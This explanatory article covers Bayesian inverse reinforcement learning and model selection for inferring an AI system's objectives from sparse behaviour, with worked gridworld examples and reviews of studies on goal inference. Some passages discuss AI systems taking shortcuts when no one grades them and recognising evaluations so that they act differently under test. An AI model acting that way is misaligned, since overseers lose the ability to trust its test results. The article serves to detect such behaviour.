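# Inferring an AI system's objectives from sparse behavioural data by Bayesian model selection

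## What does it take to infer an objective from behaviour?

An AI system's objective is whatever its actions are directed at. An observer who has seen some of those actions can try to infer the objective by reasoning backwards from them. A goal is a simple kind of objective, namely to reach or maintain one kind of state, such as a solved puzzle or a full battery. Inferring an objective is mainly useful for prediction. If a system behaves as if it had a certain goal, an observer can make reasonable forecasts of its behaviour in untested situations, as Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) explain in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*.

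Usually more than one explanation fits a system's actions. A delivery robot that turns left at a junction may be heading for the depot, or for a charging point on the same road, or it may turn left at every junction. Bayesian model selection compares such explanations by how well each predicted the actions. This requires precise definitions of an objective and of how an objective affects behaviour. Both come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from numerical rewards.

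### A robot on a small board

Suppose a robot moves on a five-by-five grid. Its state is the cell it occupies, and its actions are moving up, down, left and right. A policy gives the probability that the robot takes each action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each state (or to each action, or to a whole history). If the robot receives −1 in every cell until it reaches a goal cell, where the run ends, then a higher total reward means it reached the goal sooner.

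```
.  .  .  .  A
.  .  .  4  .
.  1  2  3  .
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  B
```

A and B are two possible goal cells. The robot starts in cell 1 and moves right to cell 2, right to cell 3, and up to cell 4.

The value of an action, written Q, is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. If the goal is A, the robot in cell 1 is five moves away, so going right or up has a value of −5. Going left or down wastes one move and takes another to undo, so its value is −7. Many treatments also use a discount factor to shrink later rewards. The board doesn't need one because every run that reaches the goal ends there.

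A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function. It is by far the most common model of the observed system in this field, according to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018). The system can be a language model as well as a robot. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B choose one move at a time on boards of this kind, drawn in text. An agent that edits software also fits the model in principle, but its state would have to include every file and message so far, and the simple arithmetic below would no longer apply.

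### From actions back to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that explains observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Several reward functions can fit the same behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always belongs to that set, since it makes every policy optimal.

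Early methods used some extra criterion to pick one reward function from the set. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) proposed keeping them all and assigning each a probability. The observer gives each reward function a prior probability before seeing any actions. This prior can be flat when little is known. For problems that resemble planning towards a goal, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior under which most states probably have low rewards and a few have high ones.

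Next comes the likelihood, the probability of the observed actions if a given reward function were the true one. This requires a planner, an assumed link from objective to behaviour that covers the system's errors as well. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the system tries to maximise its total reward, without exploring, and that its policy stays the same over time. They then let the probability of an action rise exponentially with its value, a pattern known as Boltzmann-rational choice. In the explicit form that Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) use in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ under reward function $R$ is

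$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp(\alpha\, Q(s,a,R))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\alpha\, Q(s,b,R))}$$

where the sum runs over all the actions $b$ open to the system. The number α is the rationality parameter. At α = 0 the system picks at random; as α grows, it takes the best action almost always. Because the policy does not change, the probabilities of separate actions multiply, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability of each reward function after the observations $D$:

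$$P(R \mid D) = \frac{P(R)\,\prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R)}{P(D)}$$

On the board, anyone can find Q by counting steps. In a larger world, the observer has to solve a planning problem for every candidate reward function, perhaps thousands of times, and this is the most computationally demanding part of the method. Bajgar and colleagues reduce the computation by sampling values first and then working out the rewards from them, which is much easier than working out values from rewards.

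### One update by hand

Suppose A and B each have a prior probability of one half, and α is 1. In cell 1, two of the four moves shorten the path to A and two lengthen it, and the value of each good move is 2 higher than that of each bad one. Each good move therefore has a probability of $1/(2+2e^{-2})$, or 0.440, and each bad move has a probability of 0.060. The probabilities for B are the same, but with up and down swapped.

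The first two moves, both right, are good moves towards either goal. Each has a probability of 0.440 under both hypotheses, so the odds stay even. The third move, up from cell 3, favours A because it has a probability of 0.440 if the goal is A and 0.060 if it is B. Together, the three moves have a probability of 0.085 under A and 0.012 under B. The posterior for A is therefore 0.085/(0.085 + 0.012), or about 0.88.

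Had the observer thought B nine times as likely as A to begin with, the same three moves would have left A at 0.45. The choice of α matters at least as much:

| α | P(up) if the goal is A | P(up) if the goal is B | Posterior for A, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.366 | 0.134 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.440 | 0.060 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.491 | 0.009 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.998 |

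The behaviour is the same in every row, and only the assumption about how rarely the robot slips takes the observer from undecided to nearly certain. If the upward move was in fact a slip on the way to B, the observer in the last row is almost certain of the wrong goal. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied this assumption in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, first with simulated demonstrators on gridworlds and then with people. They found that setting α too high did serious damage when the behaviour was noisy, because after a single suboptimal choice the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as α rises. Setting it too low did much less harm, and they advise erring on that side. But a lower α requires more evidence, which is a drawback when observations are few. At α = 0.5 an observer needs three moves as informative as the upward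 one to reach odds of twenty to one, while at α = 2 one move is more than enough.

The observer can estimate α as well only if something fixes the scale of the rewards, as the −1 per step does on the board, because doubling every reward and halving α leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The usual remedy, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), is to calibrate on a task whose reward function is already known. Ghosal and colleagues did this with four known reward functions and five responses to each, and in the simulations their inferences were nearly as good as with the true α. Common practice in training language models on human preferences is cruder. It typically sets α to one fixed number, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026).

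The evidence is mixed on whether AI systems err in the way the formula supposes. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes and then offered them pairs of objects, most of them unlike anything they had been rewarded for. A Boltzmann-rational choice rule with one score per object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in 89.73 per cent of held-out test pairs. This is good support for the rule as a summary of preferences, at least in direction. But the result rested on 100 runs for each of 276 pairs, and few observers have that much data.

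Arghal and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B made more wrong moves on larger boards and among more obstacles, so a value of α that fits an easy board will overestimate the model's performance on a hard one. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Boltzmann noise treats equally bad mistakes as equally likely, so an observer who trusts the formula would read the detours as a sign that getting the key is one of the model's objectives. That may be true in some sense, or the planner may be wrong, and the moves alone do not settle which.

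### Why telling observations are few

Two of the robot's three moves gave the observer no information about A and B. A log of a thousand runs, each cut off after those same two moves, would leave the odds unchanged. "Sparse" data here therefore means few observations to which the competing hypotheses give clearly different probabilities, and a very long record can be sparse. How much the observer learns also depends heavily on where the system starts. If the robot started halfway up the right-hand edge, its first move would reveal its objective. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bases a rule for choosing demonstrations on this dependence.

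The situations that would distinguish between hypotheses about a deployed AI system's objectives are often rare. A model that is honest because it values honesty and one that is honest because it expects checks will act alike until a check is plainly absent. Test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day, according to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. The expected number of sightings in a sample is the sample size times the probability of the event, as Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) set out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. A test of 1,000 queries therefore gives an expected 0.005 sightings of something that happens once in 200,000 messages. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which drew on some 1.3 million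 conversations, gives about that frequency as the lowest its method can be expected to measure. Extrapolation or a search steered towards the behaviour can estimate how often still rarer behaviour occurs, but the objective behind it must still be inferred.

An observer can build the rare situation in which the hypotheses predict different behaviour, but that takes money and effort. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that 21,730 runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000, and that a single pass of one frontier model through the GAIA benchmark can cost $2,829. The leaderboard runs averaged under two dollars each, but cheap runs do not help much if somebody first has to spend weeks designing the scenario.

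Models can also often tell when a situation has been constructed to test them, because developers tend to choose test prompts that are difficult or adversarial. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 classified traditional evaluations as evaluations almost 100 per cent of the time, but classified real traffic as evaluations only 5.4 per cent of the time. If a system acts differently when it detects a test, its test results are evidence of how it behaves when tested, and each hypothesis the observer considers must account for that difference.

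### Estimating a hypothesis and choosing between hypotheses

Choosing between A and B was an estimation problem. The observer assumed that the robot had a single, unchanging goal cell and used the data only to estimate which cell it was. The form of the hypothesis was fixed, and the goal cell was a free parameter. Most inverse reinforcement learning works this way, with many more parameters. Ramachandran and Amir's method assumes an unchanging policy as part of this fixed form, so it cannot detect that a system switched objectives halfway through, however much data it is given.

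Model selection compares the forms themselves, here called structures. A system may have one goal or several that it trades off. Its goal may stay fixed or change, either at a set time or in response to events. The reward may depend only on the present state or also on what happened earlier, as when a robot is rewarded for reaching a door only if it has already fetched a key. The system may also have no goal and act from habit or at random. Each structure has its own free parameters, and their number can be unknown. For example, *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) summarises a method by Michini and How that splits a demonstration into stretches, each with its own subgoal, and infers the number of subgoals from the data.

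A fourth move shows why estimation alone is not enough. Suppose the robot, now in cell 4, goes back down to cell 3, and take α as 2. The step down favours B exactly as strongly as the step up favoured A, so the posterior returns to one half each, as it was before any moves were observed. The four moves have a probability of 0.001 under either corner, but 1/256, or about 0.004, if the robot moves at random. The moves are therefore almost four times as probable with no goal as with either candidate goal. An observer who compares only A with B cannot discover this.

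The hypothesis that the robot headed for A and switched to B after its third move fits far better still, with a likelihood of 0.058. But that figure depends on choosing the best-fitting switch point after seeing the moves. A fair comparison has to average over every possible switch point and both orders of the goals, as the marginal likelihood does.

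## How does Bayes' rule weigh a simple objective against a complicated one?

If the robot on the board switches goals once in four moves, it can switch after the first, second or third move, and from A to B or from B to A, so the switching hypothesis has six versions. With α at 2, the best version gives the observed moves a probability of 0.058, four others give them 0.001, and the last gives them a probability close to zero. If the observer considered all six equally likely beforehand, the hypothesis as a whole gives the moves a probability of 0.010, the average of the six. Random movement gives them 0.004. The switching hypothesis therefore makes the moves 2.7 times as probable as random movement does, while its best version alone makes them 15 times as probable.

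This average is the marginal likelihood: the probability a hypothesis gave to the data, averaged over its free parameters, with each parameter value weighted by its prior probability. For a hypothesis $M$ with continuous parameters $w$, the average is an integral:

$$P(D \mid M) = \int P(D \mid w, M)\, P(w \mid M)\, dw$$

The ratio of two marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the posterior odds. The prior odds may already favour structures with fewer parts, but nothing below depends on this. On the rough scale Kass and Raftery (1995) give in *Bayes Factors*, a Bayes factor below 3 is barely worth mentioning, 3 to 20 is positive evidence, 20 to 150 is strong and anything higher is very strong. The robot's Bayes factor of 2.7 falls in the lowest category.

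### Graded and ungraded work

Suppose a system either does a task properly or takes a shortcut. An observer watches ten runs. In five the system knows that somebody will grade the result, and in five it knows that nobody will. It does the task properly in all five graded runs and in three of the ungraded ones.

Under hypothesis M1, the system has one probability $p$ of doing the task properly, whether or not the run is graded. Under M2 it has two, $p_g$ for graded runs and $p_u$ for ungraded ones. A system whose objective is the task should fit M1, and one whose objective is partly the grade should fit M2. A system that found the ungraded tasks harder would also fit M2, so the observer has to match the graded and ungraded tasks for difficulty. All the priors are uniform, meaning that every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand.

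M1 fits best at $p = 0.8$, where the ten results have a probability of $0.8^8 \times 0.2^2$, or 0.0067. M2 fits best at $p_g = 1$ and $p_u = 0.6$, where the results have a probability of $0.6^3 \times 0.4^2$, or 0.0346, which is 5.15 times as high. But M2's best fit can never be worse than M1's, because M2 is identical to M1 when its two tendencies are equal.

The marginal likelihoods follow from a standard integral:

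$$\int_0^1 p^k (1-p)^m\, dp = \frac{k!\,m!}{(k+m+1)!}$$

M1 uses one tendency for all eight proper runs and two shortcuts, so its marginal likelihood is $8!\,2!/11! = 1/495$. M2 has a factor of $5!\,0!/6! = 1/6$ for the graded runs and $3!\,2!/6! = 1/60$ for the ungraded ones, so its marginal likelihood is 1/360. The Bayes factor of 495/360, or 1.375, favours M2 only weakly. An observer who started at even odds would end with a probability of 0.58 for M2.

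Suppose there are 50 runs in the same proportions, with 25 of 25 proper when graded and 15 of 25 when ungraded. The best-fit ratio rises to about 3,600 and the Bayes factor to about 237, which moves even odds to a probability of 0.996.

Evidence for the simpler hypothesis, that behaviour is the same in both conditions, builds up much more slowly than evidence for a large difference. If the system had done four of five tasks properly in each condition, the two best fits would tie and the Bayes factor would be 1.8 in favour of M1. With 20 of 25 in each condition, it would be only 3.6. Reaching 20 at the same success rate would take about 1,600 runs in total.

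### Why flexibility has a cost

The probabilities that a hypothesis assigns to all possible data sets add up to one, so a hypothesis that allows for more outcomes must assign less probability to each. In the example there are 36 possible pairs of counts, from none proper in either condition to five proper in both. Under M2 with uniform priors, each pair has probability 1/36. M1 concentrates its probability on pairs in which the two counts are similar. The table shows the effect for a system that did all five graded tasks properly.

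| Proper ungraded runs, out of 5 | Probability under M1 | Probability under M2 | Bayes factor for M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0909 | 0.0278 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.0455 | 0.0278 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.0202 | 0.0278 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.0076 | 0.0278 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.0022 | 0.0278 | 12.8 |
| 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0278 | 77 |

Ten runs give strong evidence only if the system takes the shortcut every time nobody is grading. Small samples are a problem even when the two hypotheses are equally flexible. In *Bayesian Computational Tools*, Robert (2013) simulated data from two bell-like distributions of different shape, each with one free parameter. The Bayes factors for data from the two distributions overlapped heavily at 50 observations but separated correctly at 200.

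The standard way to put a number on the cost comes from MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*. Suppose that a hypothesis has one parameter, with a flat prior of width $\sigma_w$, and that the data narrow it down to a range of width $\sigma_{w|D}$ around the best-fitting value $\hat{w}$. The integral is then roughly the height of a peak times its width:

$$P(D \mid M) \approx P(D \mid \hat{w}, M) \times \frac{\sigma_{w|D}}{\sigma_w}$$

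The fraction on the right is called the Occam factor, after the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. It is roughly the chance that a parameter value drawn at random from the prior would fit the data. In the example, dividing each model's marginal likelihood by its best-fit likelihood gives an Occam factor of 0.30 for M1 and 0.080 for M2. M2's factor is 3.7 times smaller, which reduces its lead from 5.15 times M1's best-fit likelihood to 1.375 times M1's marginal likelihood.

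Bayes' rule penalises a parameter according to how much the data narrow its range. If the data don't narrow the range at all, the parameter's Occam factor is 1 and there is no penalty. A reward function with a separate number for each of a thousand states, of which the behaviour constrains only ten, is therefore penalised about as much as one with ten numbers, provided the priors on the numbers are independent. The penalty is large when the prior allows a wide range of values and the data then restrict the parameter to one particular value. In MacKay's example, the rule "add 4" and a certain cubic formula with fractional coefficients both fit the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. With plausible ranges for the numbers in each rule, the Bayes factor is about forty million to one in favour of "add 4".

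The same penalty appears if the observer scores predictions one run at a time. Under a uniform prior, after $k$ proper runs out of $n$, the probability that the next is proper is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. The five graded runs have a probability of 1/6 under both hypotheses. The probability that the first ungraded run is proper is then 6/7 under M1, where graded runs are evidence about ungraded ones, and 1/2 under M2, where they are not. If the three proper ungraded runs are scored first, their joint probability is 2/3 under M1 and 1/4 under M2. The two shortcuts then have a joint probability of 1/55 under M1 and 1/15 under M2. Multiplying the M2-to-M1 ratios for these two groups of runs again gives 1.375. Kass and Raftery point out that interpreting the Bayes factor as relative success in prediction makes sense even if neither hypothesis is true.

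### An approximation for large samples

Few marginal likelihoods are as easy to calculate as these. (How a computer can estimate them for hypotheses of different sizes is a subject of its own.) A popular substitute is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which needs only the best fit, the number of parameters $d$ and the number of observations $n$:

$$\log P(D \mid M) \approx \log P(D \mid \hat{w}, M) - \frac{d}{2}\log n$$

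M2 has one more parameter than M1, so the BIC divides the best-fit ratio by $\sqrt{n}$. This gives about 1.6 for ten runs and 510 for fifty, compared with exact values of 1.375 and 237.

The BIC leaves out every term that does not grow with the sample, including the prior. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, call it crude for this reason and say that in practice it tends to prefer hypotheses that are too flexible. According to Kass and Raftery, the BIC does not converge on the correct Bayes factor even in very large samples, though the error eventually becomes small relative to the logarithm of the factor. For Laplace's method, the more careful approximation from which the BIC derives, their rule of thumb is that fewer than five observations per parameter are worrying and more than twenty are usually enough. With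 ten runs, M2 has exactly five per parameter.

With fifty runs there are 25 per parameter, yet the BIC is wrong by a factor of more than two. The error comes from the graded condition, where the system did everything properly and the best-fitting tendency is exactly 1. The BIC assumes that the likelihood has a bell-shaped peak whose width shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Here the likelihood rises all the way to the edge of the possible range, and its width shrinks as $1/n$. The BIC therefore penalises M2 too little, and the error grows with the sample. At 500 runs in the same proportions, its answer is 6.5 times too high, although the Bayes factor is by then so large that the error makes no practical difference. At ten runs the BIC is close mainly by luck. Kass and Raftery had a similar problem when they tested whether the basketball player Vinnie Johnson's shooting varied between games by more than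 chance, and a more accurate calculation had to correct for it. Observers of AI systems should expect this problem often, since many of the behaviours they care about are ones that a system always or never shows.

### The width of the prior

A uniform prior over a probability has a natural width, because a probability must lie between 0 and 1, but many other parameters have no natural limits. Suppose the observer counts how many tests of its own code a system runs, and finds that it runs three more on average when graded, with a standard error of 1. Under M1 there is now no true difference, while under M2 there is one, with a flat prior over some range.

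The best fit favours M2 by $e^{9/2}$, or about 90. The Occam factor is roughly 2.5 divided by the width of the range.

| Prior range for the difference | Bayes factor for M2 | Estimate if M2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| −10 to 10 | 11.3 | 3 ± 1 |
| −100 to 100 | 1.1 | 3 ± 1 |
| −1,000 to 1,000 | 0.11 | 3 ± 1 |

Once the prior is much wider than the range the data allow, making it ten times wider lowers the Bayes factor for M2 by a factor of ten. The estimate of the difference doesn't change, so someone used to estimation may never notice that the prior matters. However well M2 fits, a wide enough prior cancels its advantage. In the limit of an infinitely wide flat prior, the smaller hypothesis always wins however badly it fits, as *The Lindley paradox* (2016) explains. M. S. Bartlett pointed out this problem in 1957, and it is now named after him. *Holes in Bayesian Statistics* (Yao and Gelman,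 2020) gives a realistic case in which an analyst adds a slope to a regression. Changing the spread of the slope's prior from 10 to 1,000 shifts the Bayes factor about a hundredfold but has essentially no effect on the estimates.

Bartlett was commenting on a related puzzle from Dennis Lindley, in which the prior stays fixed and the sample grows. Suppose the prior runs from −10 to 10 and the observed difference is always three standard errors from zero. A conventional significance test then always gives a p-value of 0.003, which counts against M1. But the standard error shrinks as data come in, so the prior becomes wider relative to it. With about 127 times as much data, the Bayes factor falls from 11.3 to 1, and with more data than that it favours M1. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) describes two ways of reading this, as a disagreement between two schools of statistics and as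 a warning about priors of infinite width.

The size of the effect makes the Bayesian result easier to accept. With 127 times the data, three standard errors amount to about a quarter of a test. M2 as specified predicted a difference of several tests, and a quarter of a test is closer to zero than to that. Kass and Raftery describe a sociological data set of 113,556 cases in which a sensible model accounted for 99.7 per cent of the deviance, a measure of misfit. A standard test rejected that model, but the Bayes factor favoured it. Logs of deployed AI systems can easily be this large, and at that size a significance test will flag nearly any difference between graded and ungraded work, however slight.

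### What an observer can do about the prior

One reply is that a very wide prior misrepresents M2. According to *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025), Bartlett's result is a paradox only for those who hold the fallacy that a diffuse prior expresses ignorance. Under a flat prior from −1,000 to 1,000, there is a 99 per cent probability that grading changes the number of tests by more than ten, which nobody believes. The observer should instead write down what they would expect if M2 were the only true hypothesis. Robert (2010), in *Bayesian computational methods*, gives this rule for every model in a comparison.

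Related cases are the best source for such a prior. Kass and Raftery report a genetic experiment that resembles the graded and ungraded runs. It tested whether a mutation was equally common in two lines of a strain of *E. coli*. Results from twelve other strains showed how large such differences usually are, and a prior built from those results gave a Bayes factor of about 15 to 1 in favour of no difference. An observer of AI systems could build a prior from a dozen earlier models in the same way.

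Even without such data, the observer can use a little knowledge to sharpen M2. If the observer assumes that grading can only improve the work, the Bayes factor for the original ten runs rises from 1.375 to 2.5. If M2 says instead that the system does at least 90 per cent of graded tasks properly, with no restriction on ungraded ones, it rises to 6.4. This gain in evidence is real, but the sharper hypothesis would have done worse on other data. Had the system taken two shortcuts in the five graded runs, M2's marginal likelihood would have been about a sixth of its value under the uniform prior. The observer must therefore choose the prior before looking at the runs. Lotfi and colleagues warn that a hypothesis concentrated on exactly the data already seen is highly constrained and scores very well, but predicts badly.

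A more cautious observer reports the Bayes factor for a range of priors. Kass and Raftery suggest halving and doubling each prior's spread and shifting its centre. In a study of human errors in database queries, this produced about ten million combinations of priors. The original Bayes factor was 8, the lowest among the reasonable priors was 3, and the published conclusion was that there was some evidence but not strong evidence. For the count of code tests, halving and doubling the range of −10 to 10 gives Bayes factors from 22 down to 5.6, so M2 is still favoured. For the ten graded and ungraded runs, the Bayes factor is 1.8 under priors that favour extreme tendencies and 1.1 under priors that favour middling ones, so the evidence is weak in both cases.

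The shape of the prior can also reduce the problem. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) examines a prior that gives equal probability to each order of magnitude of the effect between two limits. If the lower limit is 0.01, raising the upper limit from 10 to 100 lowers this prior's density within the original range by only a quarter, whereas a flat prior's density would fall by nine tenths. The observer still has to choose the limits.

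One can also leave the earliest predictions out of the score. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, train each hypothesis on part of the data and score only its predictions of the rest, averaged over many ways of dividing the data. They tested this on 100 points from a sloping line with noise. With a moderate prior on the slope, the marginal likelihood favoured the line over a constant by a factor of about 13. When they made the prior a hundred times wider, it favoured the constant by a factor of about 7. When they used a tenth of the data for training, the line scored higher than the constant under every prior they tried.

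Suppose that each half of the data in the code-test example shows a difference of three. Training on one half and scoring the other then gives a factor of 6.7 for M2, whichever range in the table the observer started from. For the ten graded and ungraded runs, the same procedure gives 1.34 when averaged over all 252 ways of splitting them into halves. This is almost the same as the full Bayes factor, because the uniform prior was not very wide. Training uses up observations, so somebody who has seen only two revealing actions can't easily spare one for it.

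### Is the marginal likelihood the right measure?

The case for the log marginal likelihood is partly mathematical. Fong and Holmes proved that, among scores that add up successive predictions, it is the only one that always gives the same total however one orders or divides the data. They also showed that it equals a sum of cross-validation scores over every possible size of test set. Cross-validation fits a hypothesis to some of the data and tests it on the rest. The sum includes the test with no training data, which depends entirely on the prior.

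Lotfi and colleagues object to using the marginal likelihood to choose among trained models. It counts a hypothesis's early predictions as much as its late ones, though the early ones indicate little about how the hypothesis will perform in future. A hypothesis with a diffuse prior can start badly, learn fast and end up as the best predictor, yet still have the lower marginal likelihood. They think the marginal likelihood correctly measures how likely a hypothesis, with its prior, was to produce the data, and that the mistake is to use it to forecast future performance. Their example of the correct use is general relativity, which left little room for adjustment and matched Mercury's orbit.

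Yao and Gelman go further. They reject Bayes factors where one hypothesis is a special case of another with a continuous parameter, and recommend weighting hypotheses by how well they predict instead. They still accept Bayes factors where the alternatives are truly separate, such as whether or not a person was at the scene of a crime. Their objection applies to the example because M1 is a special case of M2. An AI system is unlikely to have exactly the same tendency in both conditions. Kass and Raftery answer that a sharp hypothesis stands for a narrow range around it, and that the approximation is good as long as the range is less than about half a standard error wide.

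Which side is right about the example depends on what the observer wants to know. If the question is whether the system responds to grading at all, which is close to the question about the crime scene, the Bayes factor seems the right kind of measure, provided that somebody can defend the prior on the size of the response. An observer who wants to predict the next ungraded run does not need to choose a hypothesis and can average the two predictions, weighted by the hypotheses' posterior probabilities. After the original ten runs, M1 gives a probability of 0.75 that the system will do the task properly and M2 gives 0.57, so the weighted average is 0.65.

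## Does the system have one goal, several goals, a changing goal or none?

The robot that moved up from cell 3 and straight back down may have slipped on its way to a single goal, changed its goal, or had something to do in cell 4 before going on. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, raise the same three possibilities for a woman who walks down a street, suddenly turns and runs the other way. They modelled each explanation and tested which model best matched people's conclusions.

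All the models use the same Boltzmann-rational planner, with a penalty for every move until the system reaches its goal. In the single-goal model, the system heads for one location, so any detour must be noise. The changing-goal model adds a probability that the system picks a new goal after each move. The subgoal model adds a probability that the system must pass through another location on the way to its final goal. Baker and colleagues compared these models with a rule of thumb based only on the latest move. This rule is the extreme case of the changing-goal model, in which the goal can change freely after every move.

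### How people judge a moving dot

In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals and a wall. The instructions described each dot as an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. The animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. When the wall had a gap and the dot went around the wall anyway, viewers thought goal A, in the upper corner, was nearly twice as likely as goal B, in the lower corner, since a dot bound for B would have taken the short cut through the gap. If the dot then turned towards B, viewers switched to B at once. The changing-goal model's ratings switched too, while the single-goal model still rated A more likely because of all the earlier moves.

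In the second experiment, 16 people saw a path up to its last pause and then rated which goal the dot had been pursuing at an earlier point. The single-goal and subgoal models have to give the same answer for every point on a path, and they matched people's ratings poorly. In the third experiment, 23 people saw up to four complete paths by the same dot and then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. Some of the paths made a detour, always through the same square. The single-goal model always predicted the direct route. The changing-goal model treated each detour as an arbitrary change of goal, so earlier detours did little to raise the probability it gave to another one in the same place.

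| What viewers judged | Measure | Single goal | Changing goal | Subgoal | Latest move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present goal | Correlation with viewers | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| | Log marginal likelihood | −773.6 | −641.9 | −651.6 | −778.5 |
| Earlier goal | Correlation with viewers | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| | Log marginal likelihood | −1,118.5 | −832.4 | −860.1 | −1,068.1 |
| Next route | Correlation with viewers | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
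| | Log marginal likelihood | −457.2 | −294.3 | −236.5 | −391.5 |

The marginal likelihoods measure how well each model predicted the dots' movements, without using the viewers' judgments. In every experiment, the model with the highest marginal likelihood also best matched those judgments. The Bayes factor favours the changing-goal model over the subgoal model by about 16,000 to 1 in the first experiment, but favours the subgoal model by about 10²⁵ to 1 in the third. The two measures rank the other models differently. In the first experiment, the latest-move rule came a close second on correlation but last on marginal likelihood, so it is possible to guess a dot's present goal quite well from its last step and still predict its path badly.

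The experimenters drew the dots' paths, so the dots had no goals. The correlations therefore show that people reason much as these models do, but not that the people or the models would be right about a real system. The pattern of errors is more useful to an observer of AI systems. In the first experiment, all four models agreed on most trials, and nearly all the large errors of the three weaker models came at two pause points in displays with a gap in the wall.

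An earlier experiment shows how evidence for a second goal builds up. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), told 16 observers that a mouse had learned to run more or less directly to a piece of cheese. In one condition the mouse did so four times from different starting places. In the other it always ran first to an unmarked point in the middle of the box. The first path was the same in both conditions, and after seeing it everyone expected a direct run next. Observers who then saw detours became more confident with each one that the mouse would make another.

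The model behaves in the same way because its prior favours going straight to the cheese over going through any particular point. Suppose the prior odds are 100 to 1, and each detour is five times as probable if the mouse wants to visit the point. After three detours, it is more probable that the mouse wants to visit the point. The model's fit to people's ratings is weaker evidence than the correlations above, because it rests on eight average ratings and the researchers adjusted two parameters just to put the model on the same scale.

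In a simulation from the same work, the model received the same three curved paths with and without an obstacle. It favoured a simple goal when the obstacle was present and a goal with a built-in detour when there was no obstacle. A detour is evidence of a further goal only if nothing in the surroundings explains it.

### Goal or reflex

The instructions in these experiments gave viewers a reason to look for goals. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate the probability that a system has a goal at all, rather than assuming that it does. In their method, an observer can explain a system either as a device, described directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, described by what it pursues.

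The distinction, which draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is about how we describe a system, not how it works inside. Newton's laws predict a stone's fall better than assuming that the stone wants to reach the ground. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe by its mechanism or by a goal. The policy network in the Go program AlphaGo simply reacts to the position on the board, but "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description than a list of its millions of weights.

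Orseau and colleagues tested the idea on a gridworld with walls and balloons of four colours. A device there chooses each move based on its previous move and what is in the cell in front of it. There are four possible previous moves and six kinds of cell, which makes 24 contexts and more than 10¹⁴ possible deterministic rules. To allow for irregular behaviour, each context has its own unknown probabilities for the four moves, with a uniform prior. Averaging over that prior gives a move probability $(k+1)/(n+4)$ if the system has been in the same context $n$ times before and made that move $k$ times. A system that always reacts in the same way therefore soon becomes predictable, as the probability of its usual move in a context rises from 1/4 to 2/5, 3/6 and so on.

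An agent has one of the four balloons as its goal, each equally likely. Its planner differs from the Boltzmann-rational one. With probability $1-\epsilon$ the agent makes one of the best moves, and with probability $\epsilon$ it makes one of the others, where $\epsilon$ is its error rate. Nobody knows $\epsilon$, so the observer averages over every value from 0 to 1. If $k$ of the $T$ moves were among the best available, the probability of the whole sequence is

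$$\left(\prod_{\text{best moves}} \frac{1}{b_t}\right)\left(\prod_{\text{other moves}} \frac{1}{4-b_t}\right)\frac{k!\,(T-k)!}{(T+1)!}$$

where $b_t$ is the number of equally good moves at step $t$. The last factor is the integral from the example of graded and ungraded work, with errors in place of shortcuts. For each goal, the observer only has to count good and bad moves.

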